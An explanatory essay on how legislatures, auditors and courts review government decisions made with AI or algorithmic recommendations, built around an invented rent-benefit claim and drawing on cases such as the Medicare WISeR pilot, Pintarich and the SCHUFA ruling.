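# How legislatures review government decisions made on AI recommendations

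## Decisions, recommendations and the powers of a legislature

An administrative decision is one that a public body makes under a legal power and that affects one person or organisation, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a visa, fund an operation or collect a debt. Officials increasingly make such decisions with a computer system's recommendation, which may be a score, a warning flag, a draft letter or a proposed outcome. Legislative review is the examination of this work by a parliament or congress, its committees, and the auditors and ombudsmen who report to it.

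The systems vary a good deal. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025), by the legal scholars Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, describes one in Britain that predicts which social tenants are unlikely to pay their rent and another that determines which prison should hold someone. All of these systems are commonly called automated decision-making (ADM), a broad term. An *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, applies it to any use of a computer to automate part or all of the decision-making process. This includes recommending an outcome to an official, summarising the file, or matching the applicant's data against other records.

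### One benefit claim and six roles for the system

In an invented example, Dana has lost her job and applies online for help with her rent. The agency's system compares her form with tax and payroll records and gives the claim a risk score of 82 out of 100. A high score means the claim resembles earlier ones that turned out to be wrong. The system pays claims below a threshold of 70, set by agency managers, without human review, and puts those above it in an official's queue with a proposed outcome. For Dana, the proposal is refusal because of undeclared income. The official sees the score, the proposal and one payroll entry, and has forty more files to review that day. If he clicks "approve", the agency sends a refusal letter that evening. If he rings the employer instead, he may learn that the entry is Dana's last month of wages, paid late, in which case he changes the outcome and the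 agency pays the rent.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards define six roles that a system can play in a decision like this:

1. It summarises the information and lists options, and a human picks one, rejects them or asks for others.
2. It recommends a single outcome, which a human can accept, alter or reject.
3. It carries out an outcome unless a human overrides it.
4. It hands the decision over to a human.
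5. It replaces a decision that a human has already reached with a different one.
6. It reaches a decision and carries it out without any human.

The software recommends a single outcome to the official handling Dana's claim. It sent her claim to an official because of the threshold, and it pays low-scoring claims without human involvement. A minister who tells a committee that "the system only recommends" could therefore be wrong about most payments, even if the statement is true of every refusal.

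A system's role can also change in use. If the official never has time to ring an employer, the system's recommendation in practice becomes the decision. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards therefore do not limit automated decision-making to "solely" automated decisions, because a system could then fall outside the definition by including a token human with no real chance of affecting the outcome.

### What the official can see behind the score

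How much anyone can check depends on how the 82 was produced. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI systems by what people can inspect in them.

The oldest kind follows fixed rules that programmers write in code. With patience, an official can trace Dana's result to a line such as "payroll income above declared income: refuse". The benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and their failures typically came from errors in coding policy. A rule that officials can read may still be unfair or have effects that are not obvious. For example, Rystrøm and colleagues note that a rule refusing anyone unemployed for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave. It is also impossible for one person to keep track of thousands of interacting rules unaided.

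In statistical scoring, developers derive the rule from past cases. A common method, logistic regression, gives each fact about the claimant a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sum starts at −2.0, and that an earlier overpayment adds 1.5, the payroll mismatch 1.1 and a recent change of address 0.9. The total, z, is 1.5, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to 0.82, or a score of 82. Anyone who has the weights can work out that the change of address made the difference. Without it, z is 0.6, the score is 65, and Dana gets her money with no human opening the file. The official at the screen can't work this out, because the screen shows only the 82. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model of this type to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can inspect its weights.

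Logistic regression is a simple form of machine learning. More complex forms, such as random forests and deep neural networks, also derive their rules from past cases, but those rules are too complicated for even an expert to read. An auditor has to test the system by altering claims and comparing the scores, and any reasons on the official's screen are an approximation that other software computed afterwards. Rystrøm and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a private-sector case, Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants. The tool marked down applications that referred to women's colleges or sports, and there was no single rule that anyone could find and delete.

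An official who uses a language model sees more text but may know less about how a recommendation was produced. An outside company trains the model on general material, and the agency adapts it, usually without access to the training data. The model could draft Dana's refusal with a paragraph of fluent reasons, but those reasons may not be the basis of the recommendation. Fluent text can also be inaccurate. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built to help business owners with local rules, wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic systems, which are mostly language models connected to other software, act over many steps, so a check of the final output misses much of what happened. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agencies need to monitor these systems while they run.

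A scandal over badly coded rules is weak evidence about neural networks, and vice versa, but research often overlooks such differences. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they discussed could support.

### What a legislature can do, and when

The *Global Parliamentary Report* (2017), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, describes oversight as a set of linked duties. Public authorities must explain and justify their decisions, parliament must scrutinise them and make recommendations, and the authorities must then respond. Legislatures have roughly eight powers for this, listed here in the order in which they would usually be used for the system that scored Dana.

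| Power | Usual timing | What it could do about the benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising statute | Before use | Settle whether a computer may refuse a claim, and under what conditions |
| Budget | Before use, then yearly | Grant, limit or withhold the money |
| Scrutiny of delegated legislation (rules that ministers or agencies make under an Act) | As the rules appear | Let the rules on data matching stand, or strike them down |
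| Questions to ministers | Any time | Ask how many recommendations officials rejected last year |
| Committee hearings | Any time, mostly during use | Have the agency's head and the supplier explain the threshold of 70 |
| Audit and ombudsman reports | During use | Test the system on past claims; look for patterns in complaints |
| Inquiries | After signs of harm | Establish who knew what, and when |
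| Repeal or amendment | Last | Withdraw the legal power, or attach conditions to it |

Statute is the strongest of these powers before a system is used, but it has a gap for systems that only recommend. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) advises that a system that makes administrative decisions needs express authority in legislation. Senate committees then check whether the provision lets a computer make decisions that call for judgement, and whether the system might apply preset criteria inflexibly where each case should be considered on its merits. The guidance does not require this authority for a system that only recommends. In Australia, a refusal like Dana's would therefore not need a new Act, but paying the low-scoring claims automatically would.

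American legislators have used several of these powers at once in a current case involving WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in six states have had to seek advance approval for certain procedures or face a review before payment. Private companies carry out the reviews using AI and earn a share of the money saved. The pilot's rules require a clinician to review every denial, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

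The health department set up WISeR without a new Act, using an existing power to test payment models, and announced the pilot in a notice. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure. The department regarded the notice as guidance and did not send it. In December 2025 four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, whether the department should have sent it, according to a timeline from the Senate Finance Committee (2026). GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that it should have. The department had argued that the medical criteria stayed the same. GAO replied that a change of procedure is enough to require submission if it could affect the outcome of claims. That reasoning would cover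 many recommendation systems, but GAO's decision came on 12 May, more than four months after the pilot began.

Olsen (2026) reported in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that the House Appropriations Committee voted on 9 June to end the WISeR pilot by barring federal money for it in a spending bill. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The spending bill stalled, and a stopgap law keeps WISeR running until at least 11 December 2026.

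Other powers depend less on a majority but also compel the government less. In April British ministers put regulations about a code of practice for AI and automated decision-making before Parliament. The UK Parliament's record of the regulations (2026) lists the "made negative" procedure, in which rules that a minister has already signed remain law unless either House votes to reject them before a deadline. In February a member asked whether the government keeps a register of its AI systems. The minister replied nine days later and described a standard format in which departments publish details of their tools (reproduced by Parallel Parliament in *Government Departments*, 2026).

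Ireland has gone further than most countries in using committees to oversee AI. Since November 2024 it has had a committee that covers the use of AI in every department, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026). Auditors can give such committees evidence and also influence agencies directly. For example, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) gives audit committees inside British public bodies points to consider when they oversee AI projects. In Australia, the public accounts committee held an inquiry and found that the public sector was not open enough about algorithmic decisions. In February 2025 it recommended a parliamentary committee dedicated to AI.

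That inquiry appears in the IPU's tracker, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which now covers 68 countries. Much of what the tracker lists concerns deepfakes and the regulation of companies, so the number is not a reliable measure of how many parliaments examine their own government's decisions. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards doubt that British select committees can do much even when they try, because in practice they have little power to stop or alter a system already in use.

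### The official's check and the legislature's check

People use "human oversight" to mean both an official's review of individual cases and a legislature's review of the whole system, including its officials. The official handling Dana's claim has her file and can change her outcome, but he has no way of knowing that the threshold is badly placed or that his colleagues approve 99 of every 100 proposed refusals. A legislative committee can demand those figures, but it cannot tell whether Dana's payroll entry was late wages.

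A legislature that confuses the two checks can mistake an assurance about one for an answer about the other. The statement "An official makes every decision" describes the check on the case, but it does not show whether officials ever disagree with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, considers many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems overly optimistic and examines them one by one (EDPS, 2025).

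WISeR has both kinds of check, with the agency that runs Medicare in between. On 17 March 2026 that agency wrote to Virtix Health, the reviewing company in Washington State, about "denial patterns that raise questions" over its compliance. Such a pattern is visible only across many files, however carefully a clinician reads each one. The letter does not establish that any patient lost necessary care. According to Hanson, the letter became public in late October through a lawsuit by a digital-rights group, three months after the Senate voted.

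Dana can challenge the refusal herself. In merits review, a tribunal or another official decides her claim afresh on the facts and can replace refusal with payment. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the agency acted lawfully; if it did not, the claim usually goes back to the agency for a new decision. Legislative review deals with the law, the money and the people in charge, without changing the decision on her claim. It can therefore address faults that would remain even after many successful appeals. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards point out that even a judgment against the government cannot resolve systemic problems with the technology.

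How hard a legislature can press the government depends partly on the constitution. In a parliamentary system the government needs parliament's support to stay in office, and ministers answer questions there in person. In a presidential system voters choose the head of government separately, and congress cannot remove a president over a bad benefits system except by impeachment, so it has to rely on statutes, funding and hearings. *Tools for Legislative Oversight*, which compared 83 countries using data from 2001, found more oversight tools in parliamentary systems. But a parliament may not use the tools it has, and a majority that can bring down its own ministers has good reason to protect them. Party loyalty matters in Washington too. The Senate vote on WISeR followed party lines, as Olsen (2026) noted in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Yet five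 weeks earlier a Republican-led House committee had voted to cut off the pilot's funding. In the UNDP and IPU report, members of parliament name a lack of resources as their greatest obstacle.

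## What legislative review is for, and when it should happen

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, contains a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

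Each part can fail without the others. In the invented case of Dana's rent claim, the head of the agency might explain to a committee why managers set the threshold for human review at 70. Without figures on wrong refusals, the committee can't judge whether the explanation is sound. If it has the figures but can't make anyone act on them, later claimants will be treated the same way.

People usually account for their actions afterwards. Much of the disagreement about AI recommendations is over whether reviewing them afterwards is soon enough, or whether legislators should examine a system before it affects anyone.

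### Patrols, fire alarms and people who do not know

The American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made the classic case for waiting for complaints in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrols", Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, which direct their attention to what voters care about and leave much of the monitoring to others, because patrols take up time on conduct that nobody minds. In their view, critics who saw few patrols had wrongly concluded that Congress neglected oversight.

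This works only if somebody raises the alarm. Dana knows that the agency refused her claim, but if her letter doesn't mention a score, she can't complain about one. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards quote the researcher Joanna Redden's observation that people often learn that a system affected them only after something goes wrong or a controversy becomes public. One British tool picks out immigration cases for officers to act on, using filters that include nationality, age and another legally protected characteristic. The government blacked out that characteristic when it released documents about the tool, so people whose cases were picked because of it have no way to know.

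A low number of complaints is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency sends out 20,000 debt notices a week on a system's recommendation and that 5% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. One in twenty people with a wrong notice complains, and so does one in a hundred of those with a correct notice. The agency then receives 50 justified complaints and 190 unjustified ones each week. Its minister can truthfully tell a committee that only about 1% of recipients complained and that officials rejected about four in five complaints, even though 950 people a week receive a wrong notice and don't complain. Mistakes in people's favour would produce hardly any complaints.

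Relying on outsiders to alert legislators to problems works better when an organisation has the time and skill to keep watch. In March 2020 Britain's National Health Service hired the data company Palantir for £1, without a public tender, to help build a store of Covid-19 data. The contract became public only after privacy campaigners asked questions, and the extension after the trial cost £23.5 million. In the American WISeR pilot, a digital-rights group's lawsuit led to the release of the government's letter about patterns of denial. In both cases the warning came after the government had committed itself. Legislators could make such warnings more useful by requiring agencies to state in every decision letter that an AI system was involved, but they would still hear only from people who suspected a mistake.

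### Discretion in the hands of designers

Even a legislature that actively monitors agencies has to know where to look. Bovens and Stavros Zouridis addressed this in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drawing on Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In older, street-level agencies, officials who deal with the public have considerable freedom in applying the law. In a screen-level agency, officials still handle cases, but a computer structures their choices. In a system-level agency, the computer handles routine cases, and the people who turn the law into software hold the discretion that matters.

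The grants and fines followed fairly definite rules, so the study is only indirect evidence about machine learning. Still, its description fits Dana's agency quite well. The agency's refusals are screen-level decisions and its automatic payments are system-level ones. For both, developers chose which past claims to use and what to count as an error, and managers set the threshold. Caseworkers made none of these choices. The threshold applies to every claim, so a harsh one affects more claims than a harsh caseworker, who handles forty files a day.

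Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that correcting one biased official on appeal does little about the thousands of others, whereas correcting an algorithm changes every case it handles. A legislature that can see an algorithm's design therefore has more to gain from examining that design than from questioning caseworkers.

Andrew Le Sueur's *Robot Government* (2016) discusses what automated government means for Parliament. British ministers have to put bills before Parliament, and they lay many regulations before it, but they can usually introduce software that applies those laws without doing either. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite Le Sueur's chapter when they question whether Parliament can currently scrutinise automated government.

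### Three gaps in scrutiny

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards follow a British system from design to courtroom and find a gap in scrutiny at each of three stages. They call the three gaps together the "deficient scrutiny problem".

There is little sign that anyone checks systems against data protection, equality and human rights law during design and purchase. Programmers have to turn legal concepts into code, sometimes without help from anyone who knows the relevant law. Outsiders often can't ask the developer about this. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, listed at least 55 automated tools on its register, and the developer of at least 29 was undisclosed or unknown.

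The second gap comes between design and use. A bill goes through public stages, and the debates leave a record of why Parliament chose one policy over another. Software can have a similar effect on people's lives without going through public stages or leaving such a record.

The third gap is in the courts, where judges may defer to the government without examining the system. The evidence is mixed and doesn't establish that they usually do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, courts ruled on policies that relied on software without examining how the software worked, but not all of that software made or recommended decisions, and judges tend to give governments more room in an emergency. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, by contrast, the Court of Appeal closely examined the evidence on South Wales Police's use of facial recognition and found that use unlawful.

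Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose two remedies. The first is a compulsory impact assessment of an AI system during its design or before its purchase, covering equality and human rights as well as data protection. If the assessment found the system inadequate, the government could not use it. This would move the burden of proof from the person harmed to the government and its supplier. They recognise that an assessment can become a formality, and they leave open whether a new AI commission, a parliamentary committee or a forum of existing regulators should supervise it.

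The second proposed remedy is for use in court. In judicial review, the British government has a "duty of candour" to give the court a full and accurate account of the relevant facts. The remedy would add audits of the algorithm to that account, with technical experts to help judges understand them. The audits could expose a fault, but only after someone has brought a case.

Neither remedy depends on a vote in Parliament. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards believe that legislation could give Parliament a role before deployment if the political will existed, but they doubt Parliament has the capacity for that role. They point to crowded timetables, short debates, government majorities and members who depend on their party's leaders.

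They also note that if Parliament began to approve systems, judges might be unable to consider how carefully it had done so, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. A hasty approval could then leave a system with less scrutiny than the courts alone would have given it.

### Requiring a human, and what that can excuse

Many governments have instead required a human to oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found three approaches to oversight.

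| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by a computer | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| Insist that a human keeps discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The restrictions on solely automated decisions do not protect Dana, since an official clicked "approve" on her refusal. Twelve of the policies let people ask for a human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know about this right and can wait for the result.

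Policies that require discretion assume that officials will use it to correct the system's mistakes. Those that require "meaningful" input generally expect the official to have the authority to disagree, to understand how the system works, and to weigh its output against everything else in the file. None sets a standard for whether a particular arrangement is meaningful. Green concludes from research on how people work with algorithms that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight.

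Green also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentencing judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that can only accompany decisions judges would have made anyway.

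Human oversight can also shift blame onto lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy work by investigators. In Green's view, the chief and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

These examples show how the excuse works but not how common it is. Ten of the 41 documents concern American risk-scoring tools that Green chose because they were controversial, so the survey isn't a representative sample of the world's policies. Green also didn't measure whether legislators ask fewer questions once they hear that a human signs off each case. But one part of the argument doesn't depend on that evidence, because even a perfect human check would only make a system more accurate, and some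 people object to predictive policing or facial recognition however accurate it is.

### Justification first, then approval

Green would have agencies justify a high-stakes system in writing and win democratic approval before adopting it.

In its justification, the agency first considers whether the use should be banned outright. If not, it considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the system has performed in rigorous, open tests. A trustworthy system could do most of the work on decisions that need little judgement. Officials should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the system is untrustworthy. In the cases between, they would also decide alone unless research showed that the system improved their decisions.

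The agency would also have to provide evidence that the human check works. Green suggests laboratory trials with members of the public, then trials with the officials who would use the system, and then monitoring after launch. At the time of the survey, no policy required agencies to test officials and the system together before use.

The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would decide. For local governments, Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must report on the technology's purpose, effects and controls. The city council then discusses the report in public and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a version of "notice and comment", the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to them.

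The vote may still be necessary after a technical audit. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) explains that people ask who had the right to introduce a system, for what reasons, and how they can challenge it, as well as whether it works. Abiri's main example is social media, where companies gave people far more opportunity to publish but still met with distrust over who set the rules. The example supports the general point, but it is not evidence that a council's vote would make people like Dana more willing to accept a refusal.

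### How quickly errors accumulate

Early review is valuable partly because errors accumulate. An agency that sends 20,000 notices a week, 5% of them wrong, makes 1,000 errors a week, or 104,000 over two years if nobody finds the fault.

Before launch, reviewers could run the system on real cases without sending any notices, pick 400 at random and work out the correct answer to each. They should expect to find 20 errors. The number would usually fall between 12 and 28, and even the low end would suggest an error rate of about 3%. At twenty minutes a case, the work would take 133 hours, or less than four weeks for one person.

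Checking every notice after launch costs far more:

| Time per notice | Hours a week | Full-time staff (37.5-hour week) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 667 | About 18 |
| 20 minutes | 6,667 | About 178 |

Two minutes is enough to read the screen and click, but not to ring an employer. A government could hire 18 people and truthfully say that a human checks every notice, but a check likely to find the errors would need ten times as many people.

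A sample of 400 notices has about a two in three chance of missing a fault that affects one notice in a thousand, yet that fault would harm 20 people a week, or 2,080 over two years. Claimants' circumstances and the software may also change after launch. A legislature that requires testing before use therefore still needs routine checks and reviews prompted by complaints afterwards.

The reviewers also need correct answers to compare with the system's. If the agency has misread the law and the reviewers accept its reading, all 400 cases could pass. Someone has to check the legal basis separately, which is one reason to include the law in an impact assessment.

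### Objections to approval before use

Delay is an obvious objection, and Green says little about it. Caputo notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air, through notice and comment. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and the preamble to the rule ran to 200 pages. Extending that procedure to every high-stakes system could keep good ones out of use for years.

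Whether a delay does harm depends on whether the system would make fewer errors than unaided officials. If officials now get 8% of the 20,000 weekly notices wrong, a system with a 5% error rate would prevent 600 errors a week, so a twelve-week review would allow 7,200 avoidable errors. If officials get only 3% wrong, the same system would add 400 errors a week, which a delay would avoid. Green accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants in some policy settings, and so opposes a general ban. The agency's written case should therefore include the officials' own error rate, preferably on the same 400 files, so that legislators don't compare the system with an error-free alternative.

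The test is quick, so a legislature could require it for every high-stakes system and keep full public proceedings for the most contentious ones. That would weaken Green's proposal but address much of the complaint about delay.

Legislators may also lack the expertise and the time. Caputo writes that members of Congress divide their attention among hundreds of policy areas, have few staff, and work from records that the agencies mostly control. American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, and a single hearing on each "high-impact" use would mean 445 hearings. Cambridge's ordinance covers one kind of technology in one city, so it is weak evidence that a national legislature could manage the same procedure.

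Lack of time is a bigger obstacle for members than lack of technical knowledge. They don't need to read code to ask for the system's error rate, officials' error rate on the same cases, and the results for different groups of claimants, and auditors can check the answers.

Control by the governing majority is harder to overcome. Ministers with a majority can usually win approval for a system their department wants. Parliament's approval could then serve as an excuse, as Green finds that checks by officials do. A duty to publish the evidence before the vote would reduce this risk, because opposition members, journalists and claimants' lawyers could use the test results even if the majority ignored them.

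### Using AI to review government decisions

If legislators lack time, AI might save them some. Caputo argues that courts and Congress have long struggled to follow the work of expert agencies, so they have relied on reviewing procedure. They check that an agency kept a record and gave reasons, which they can do without knowing whether its decision was right. Caputo proposes that they use AI to examine the substance of agencies' decisions.

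Congressional staff could ask an AI system about the whole record behind a major rule, such as which assumptions produced a cost estimate and how different assumptions would change it. The system could also alert members to rules that matter to them. Congress's own support bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, could run it. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on, covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and changes, and whether officials actually use their discretion. They would have to notify the public when a change to a system significantly altered outcomes. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed a proper audit, though challengers could still point to specific flaws.

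The question-answering tool suits major rules, which have long records. Decisions like Dana's are very numerous and have short files. For these, Caputo suggests estimating error rates from samples and appeals. In a week when human reviewers have time for only 400 of 20,000 files, AI could extend that work by reading them all.

No working committee has tried this design yet. Caputo acknowledges that the dossier will just be more paperwork if the cost of auditing rises in proportion to the complexity of the systems. Caputo also concedes that AI can't make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to.

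A deeper objection is that the reviewer would then depend on AI too. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, warned that people who use AI for governance may be unable to understand its decisions or tell whether it serves their interests. The paper's partial answer, drawn from administrative law, is to delegate limited tasks, require reasons and follow set procedures. But a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and committee staff may defer to their tool as readily as caseworkers do to theirs. If both tools run on the same company's model, they may also make the same mistakes.

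The objection is weaker when the tool reports a problem than when it reports none. If it flags a notice because a payroll entry shows late wages, staff can check that entry in the file. When it clears a notice, there is no particular finding to check, so staff would need to review some of the cleared files themselves. Suppose the tool correctly flags 700 of the week's 1,000 wrong notices and clears the other 19,300 notices, including 300 that are wrong. In a random sample of 400 cleared notices, staff should find about six wrong ones. The committee could use that count to estimate how many wrong notices the tool misses.

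## Who counts in law as the decision-maker

A committee that finds 20 errors in a sample of 400 notices needs to hold someone accountable for them. In Dana's case, the candidates are the official who clicked "approve", the managers who set the threshold, the head of the agency, the minister and the company that supplied the software. Statutes, judgments and official guidance determine which of them the law treats as the decision-maker and what that person must do before deciding. These sources show what the law requires, and an agency's practice can fall well short of it.

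### A computer's decision under an official's name

Australia relies on deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's drafting guidance, updated in March 2026, sets out how to write one.

The clause first gives the system express authority to decide, which it needs because Parliament normally gives a power to a person, such as the secretary of a department. Since 2001, a section of the social security legislation has provided such authority by letting the secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

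Drafters must then use the clause to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. They usually do this by providing that the person "is taken" to have made whatever decision the system makes. They nominate whoever holds the power under the rest of the Act, normally the minister, the department's secretary or an agency's chief executive. The guidance also allows them to nominate an agency that is a legal person in its own right, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to nominate a natural person.

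Finally, the clause may let an official substitute a different decision when the system gets one wrong. Suppose Dana's agency had such a clause for its automatic payments, and the system paid another claimant too little. In law, the head of the agency set that payment, although he knew nothing about the claimant. An official could replace it with the right amount. The claimant might still think the new amount is too low, so under the guidance, agencies should work out in advance whether a substituted decision can go to merits review.

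A deeming provision gives every automated decision a legal decision-maker whom a tribunal can overrule and a legislative committee can question. The provision doesn't require the decision-maker to have seen the case or to know how the system works.

The Attorney-General's Department (2024), in *Use of automated decision-making by government*, counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Parliament added these clauses one at a time over more than twenty years, and their terms differ. Some only grant the authority. A 2024 law on a register of text-message senders also requires the head of the communications regulator to announce online that the regulator has automated decisions, and under which provisions. Some clauses cover only decisions, while others also cover actions such as starting an investigation.

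The count is a poor measure of how much computers decide, since one clause can cover millions of payments and most of the systems involved follow fairly simple rules. It also leaves out recommendations, which need no clause. If a computer recommends a decision and a human signs it off with little or no analysis, as in one arrangement the department described, the human is still the decision-maker in law. The department suggested in a consultation paper that some automated steps influence the outcome so heavily that they should carry the same safeguards as a fully automated decision. It was consulting because a royal commission had called for one consistent framework. Sixteen months later, agencies still had to settle each clause separately with the department under the drafting guidance, and in 2026 Parliament was examining new automation clauses for the national disability insurance scheme.

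### A letter without a decision behind it

An Australian tax case shows what can happen where there is no deeming provision. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,788, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. An officer discussed the request with both men, then keyed some details into a computer system that produced letters from templates. The system sent out a letter that he had not read. According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115, described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time.

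The tax office later told Pintarich that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. He argued that the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, and that the office couldn't decide the same thing twice. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one.

All three judges thought Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter. But the majority held that a decision needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached a conclusion about when the tax was due but not about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The letter therefore did not amount to a decision on the interest. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to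 arise often.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, agreed that decisions generally involve a mental process, but wrote that this description "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority had taken its test from an immigration case about whether a tribunal member had finished deciding before a late submission arrived. Nobody in that case doubted that a human had thought about the matter. Kerr would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. By that standard, Pintarich should have won. Kerr reasoned that the tax office could not have disowned the letter if the officer had dictated it and signed the typed version without checking it. He also noted that a bank had lent money in reliance on the letter, and he doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend more on automated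 systems.

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). According to Lian in *A bad look ATO speaks up on Federal Court ruling*, senators pressed the head of the tax office about the case at an estimates hearing, where they question officials about spending and administration.

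The software in this case was a mail merge, far simpler than machine learning, but the majority's test matters for any system that acts alone, because a computer has no mental process of the kind the judges meant. Without a deeming provision, the agency that pays Dana's neighbours automatically might later be able to say that it never decided to pay them. The test matters less for the refusal of Dana's claim, because the official who clicked "approve" meant to refuse it. Under the majority's reasoning, he didn't need to have thought carefully.

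### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A national parliament can therefore allow an agency to automate such decisions, as long as it also legislates for the safeguards.

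Read literally, Article 22 does not apply if an agency has a person click to approve the automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first ruling on the article, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

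The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so it significantly affected OQ. The court was also worried about "a lacuna in legal protection", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the score were only a preparatory step, the lender would have to give an explanation it didn't have, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was produced, wouldn't have to explain it.

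In Australia, by contrast, courts do not generally treat a conclusion reached on the way to a final decision as a separate decision. Dana could challenge the refusal there, but probably not the score of 82.

The SCHUFA ruling is less certain to help Dana in Europe. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas Dana's agency both calculates the score and refuses the claim, so the gap in legal protection that concerned the court is absent. Her lawyer could still argue that officials who approve 99 of every 100 proposed refusals draw strongly on the system. The court set no percentage, but an override rate obtained by a committee could become evidence in a case like hers.

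The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states' first compromise draft left the change out. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. Negotiations with the European Parliament follow, and the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling apply until they finish.

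### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act addresses the human at the screen more directly. Its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to:

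- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case
- stop the system.

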